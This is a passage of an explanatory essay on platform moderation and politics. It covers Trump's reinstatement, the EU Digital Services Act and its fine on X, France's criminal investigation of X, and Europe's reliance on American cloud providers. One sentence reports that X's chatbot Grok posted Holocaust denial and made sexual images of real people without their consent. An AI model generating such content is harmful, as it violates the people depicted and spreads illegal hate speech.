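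Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, records that Twitter, Facebook and Instagram had all reinstated Trump by 25 January 2023. Twitter did so after Elon Musk bought the company and polled its users. American law had not changed. In early 2025 Meta agreed to pay $25 million, and X reportedly about $10 million, to settle Trump's lawsuits over the bans. A judge had already dismissed his case against Twitter, so the payments probably had more to do with his return to the presidency than with the strength of his legal claims.

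Epelboin's chapter is also about political pressure, and its title says that Mark Zuckerberg confirmed a supposed conspiracy theory. The title probably refers to Zuckerberg's letter to a congressional committee in August 2024, or to his statements in January 2025, when he ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States. In the letter, he wrote that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta to remove posts about Covid-19, that the pressure was wrong, and that Meta had made the decisions to remove them itself.

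The letter therefore confirms the pressure but not government control. The US Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in *Murthy v. Missouri* in June 2024, when it dismissed a challenge to officials' contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs had not shown that those contacts, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions on their posts. Epelboin's suspicion of hidden cooperation is well supported here, but it is much harder to establish how often officials' requests changed the outcome.

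### The Digital Services Act and the charge of censorship

The DSA is the EU law that sets duties for online platforms, including assessing risks to elections. Its critics see it as a way for governments to apply that sort of pressure openly. Civilization Works (2025), an American group founded by Michael Shellenberger, one of the journalists who published the Twitter Files, warned in a September 2025 report that the EU and France might soon force platforms to censor American users. Its main example is Thierry Breton, who, as the European commissioner in charge of the DSA, threatened Musk with sanctions over an interview with Trump on X. The report places the threat after the interview, but Breton published his letter hours before it, in August 2024, which if anything makes the intervention look worse. The European Commission said he had not cleared the letter with its president, and it took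 no action over the interview.

The DSA does not list forbidden opinions and leaves national and other EU laws to define what is illegal. A platform notified of illegal content must deal with it or risk liability. If a platform removes or demotes a post, including through a shadowban, it must normally give the author its reasons and a way to appeal. X hid the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch user, from search after he posted about a European Commission proposal. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken the DSA by failing to explain the restriction properly.

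Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU have heavier duties. Each year they must assess "systemic risks", including harm to elections and civic debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The charge of censorship is strongest here. According to an article in the Revue politique et parlementaire, some of the criteria are general enough to allow subjective readings that would amount to censorship, though it notes that this warning comes mainly from supporters of the broader American idea of free speech. A company unsure what counts as harm to civic debate may remove lawful posts to be safe, even if no official asks it to.

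The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. It objected that anyone could buy the blue checkmark, which users might take for proof of identity, that X's public archive of advertisements was poor, and that researchers faced obstacles in getting data. None of these findings required X to remove an opinion, and better access to data would help researchers test claims of hidden bias, including Epelboin's. X has challenged the fine in court. The Commission's other inquiries into X will better test the critics' fear. The one into how X handles illegal content and disinformation was still open when the Commission announced the fine, and in January 2026 the Commission began another into X's chatbot, Grok, and widened its examination of the recommendation algorithm.

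Epelboin's chapter ends with Brazil and Europe, which differ in their power to block a platform. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X nationwide from 30 August to 8 October 2024 after the company refused to suspend certain accounts and appoint a legal representative, and X then complied. Under the EU's DSA, a court can order a temporary suspension only as a last resort, for a persistent breach that causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens life or safety.

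### The French criminal investigation of X

French prosecutors are pursuing X separately, under criminal law. In January 2025 Éric Bothorel, an MP from Macron's camp, complained to the Paris prosecutor that changes to X's algorithm had reduced the variety of opinions there, and cited Musk's personal interventions. The prosecutor's office examined his complaint and a similar one. In July it asked the gendarmerie to investigate X for altering the operation of a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data, in both cases as an organised group.

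France created the first of these offences mainly to deal with hackers who interfere with other people's computers, so prosecutors would have to explain how a company can unlawfully alter a system it owns. They might argue that it secretly changed a service users relied on, but a court could well find that ranking posts badly, or even with a political slant, is not that crime. The experiments with X's feed show that ranking can shift some opinions, but not that anyone broke the law. X called the investigation politically motivated and refused to hand over its algorithm.

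The case has since grown to include posts by Grok that denied the Holocaust and sexual images it made of real people without their consent. In February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris offices and summoned Musk and the company's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. The newer allegations fit existing law more easily, since denying the Holocaust is a crime in France. Civilization Works, which published its report before the search, groups the case with the prosecution of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, and says both show France turning criminal justice into a weapon, a description that fits the complaint about the algorithm better than the one about the images.

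### Dependence on American technology

Two days after Twitter permanently banned Trump, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a smaller network popular with his supporters. Apple and Google had already removed it from their app stores. Parler went offline for about a month. The three companies did not moderate its users' posts, but they judged that it had failed to control calls for violence, and they could enforce that judgment because Parler had no ready substitute for their services.

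The French often call the companies with this kind of power GAFAM, for Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft. The name leaves out X and the Chinese-owned TikTok, so it fits the debate about infrastructure better than the one about elections. An essay in La Vie des idées (2024) connects technology firms' market power to their politics, arguing that they control the main spaces for online speech and press for internet laws that suit them. It adds that civil-rights campaigners, unions and minorities were the main groups invoking the First Amendment in court until the 1970s, after which companies increasingly did so too. A firm can therefore defend its business interests by appealing to its users' freedom.

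Europe's reliance on these companies is greatest in the cloud, the rented computing and storage on which other services run. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market and European providers about 15%. A speaker at an Assemblée nationale hearing called French policy a failure and a "schizophrenia", because the country was massively dependent on non-European technology despite years of speeches about sovereignty.

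Storing data in Europe does not remove the legal side of this dependence. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to require companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never reach the American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened.

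This closely resembles Epelboin's suspicion about the Amesys systems, except that France was then the supplier. He blamed the French state and the companies that worked with it. There is no record of whom he blames for Europe's own dependence or what he would do about it.

In June 2026, the European Commission presented its answer, a "technological sovereignty package" planned around a law on cloud computing and AI and a revision of the EU's programme for making computer chips. Pierre Buhler, a former French diplomat, read the package as a blunt reminder of how deep the problem goes. His *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* (2026) describes a dependence that covers the whole digital environment of European companies and consumers, and that Europeans had accepted for years because it did not hurt, much as they had accepted their reliance on American weapons.

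Two researchers at the AI Now Institute, an American policy group, argue that the EU wrongly treats cloud computing and AI as separate markets, since control over AI is impossible without control over the cloud, according to Journal du Net's *Souveraineté de l'IA* (2026). A French company can train its own model and still depend on an American supplier for the machines that run it.

Replacing those suppliers would be slow and expensive. The "EuroStack" proposal, a group of experts' plan for European alternatives at every level from chips to software, put the investment needed at about €300 billion over ten years. France's Health Data Hub, which gathers medical data for research, chose Microsoft as its host. In 2020 the health minister promised to move it within two years, but it was still there in 2025. A customer who leaves a large cloud provider has to rewrite software and retrain staff,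 and may lose services that smaller rivals don't offer.

For that reason, some specialists prefer a narrower aim. Atlantico's *Et si nous avions tout faux en nous focalisant sur notre souveraineté* (2026), a discussion in which Epelboin does not take part, starts from the Dutch government's veto of an American takeover of Solvinity, which hosts part of the Netherlands' digital identity system. The discussion is about how to keep dependencies from becoming strategic vulnerabilities. On that view, a state would protect the few systems it could not do without and keep buying the rest from the best suppliers. This seems more realistic than replacing everything, although a government has to identify its critical systems before a crisis occurs.

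None of this would change what Europeans see on X. Even if a French ministry moved all its files to French servers, an American company would still rank the posts that French voters read. That ranking is a matter for the DSA and the courts. European ownership would not remove Epelboin's older worry about surveillance either, since the companies he suspected were French.
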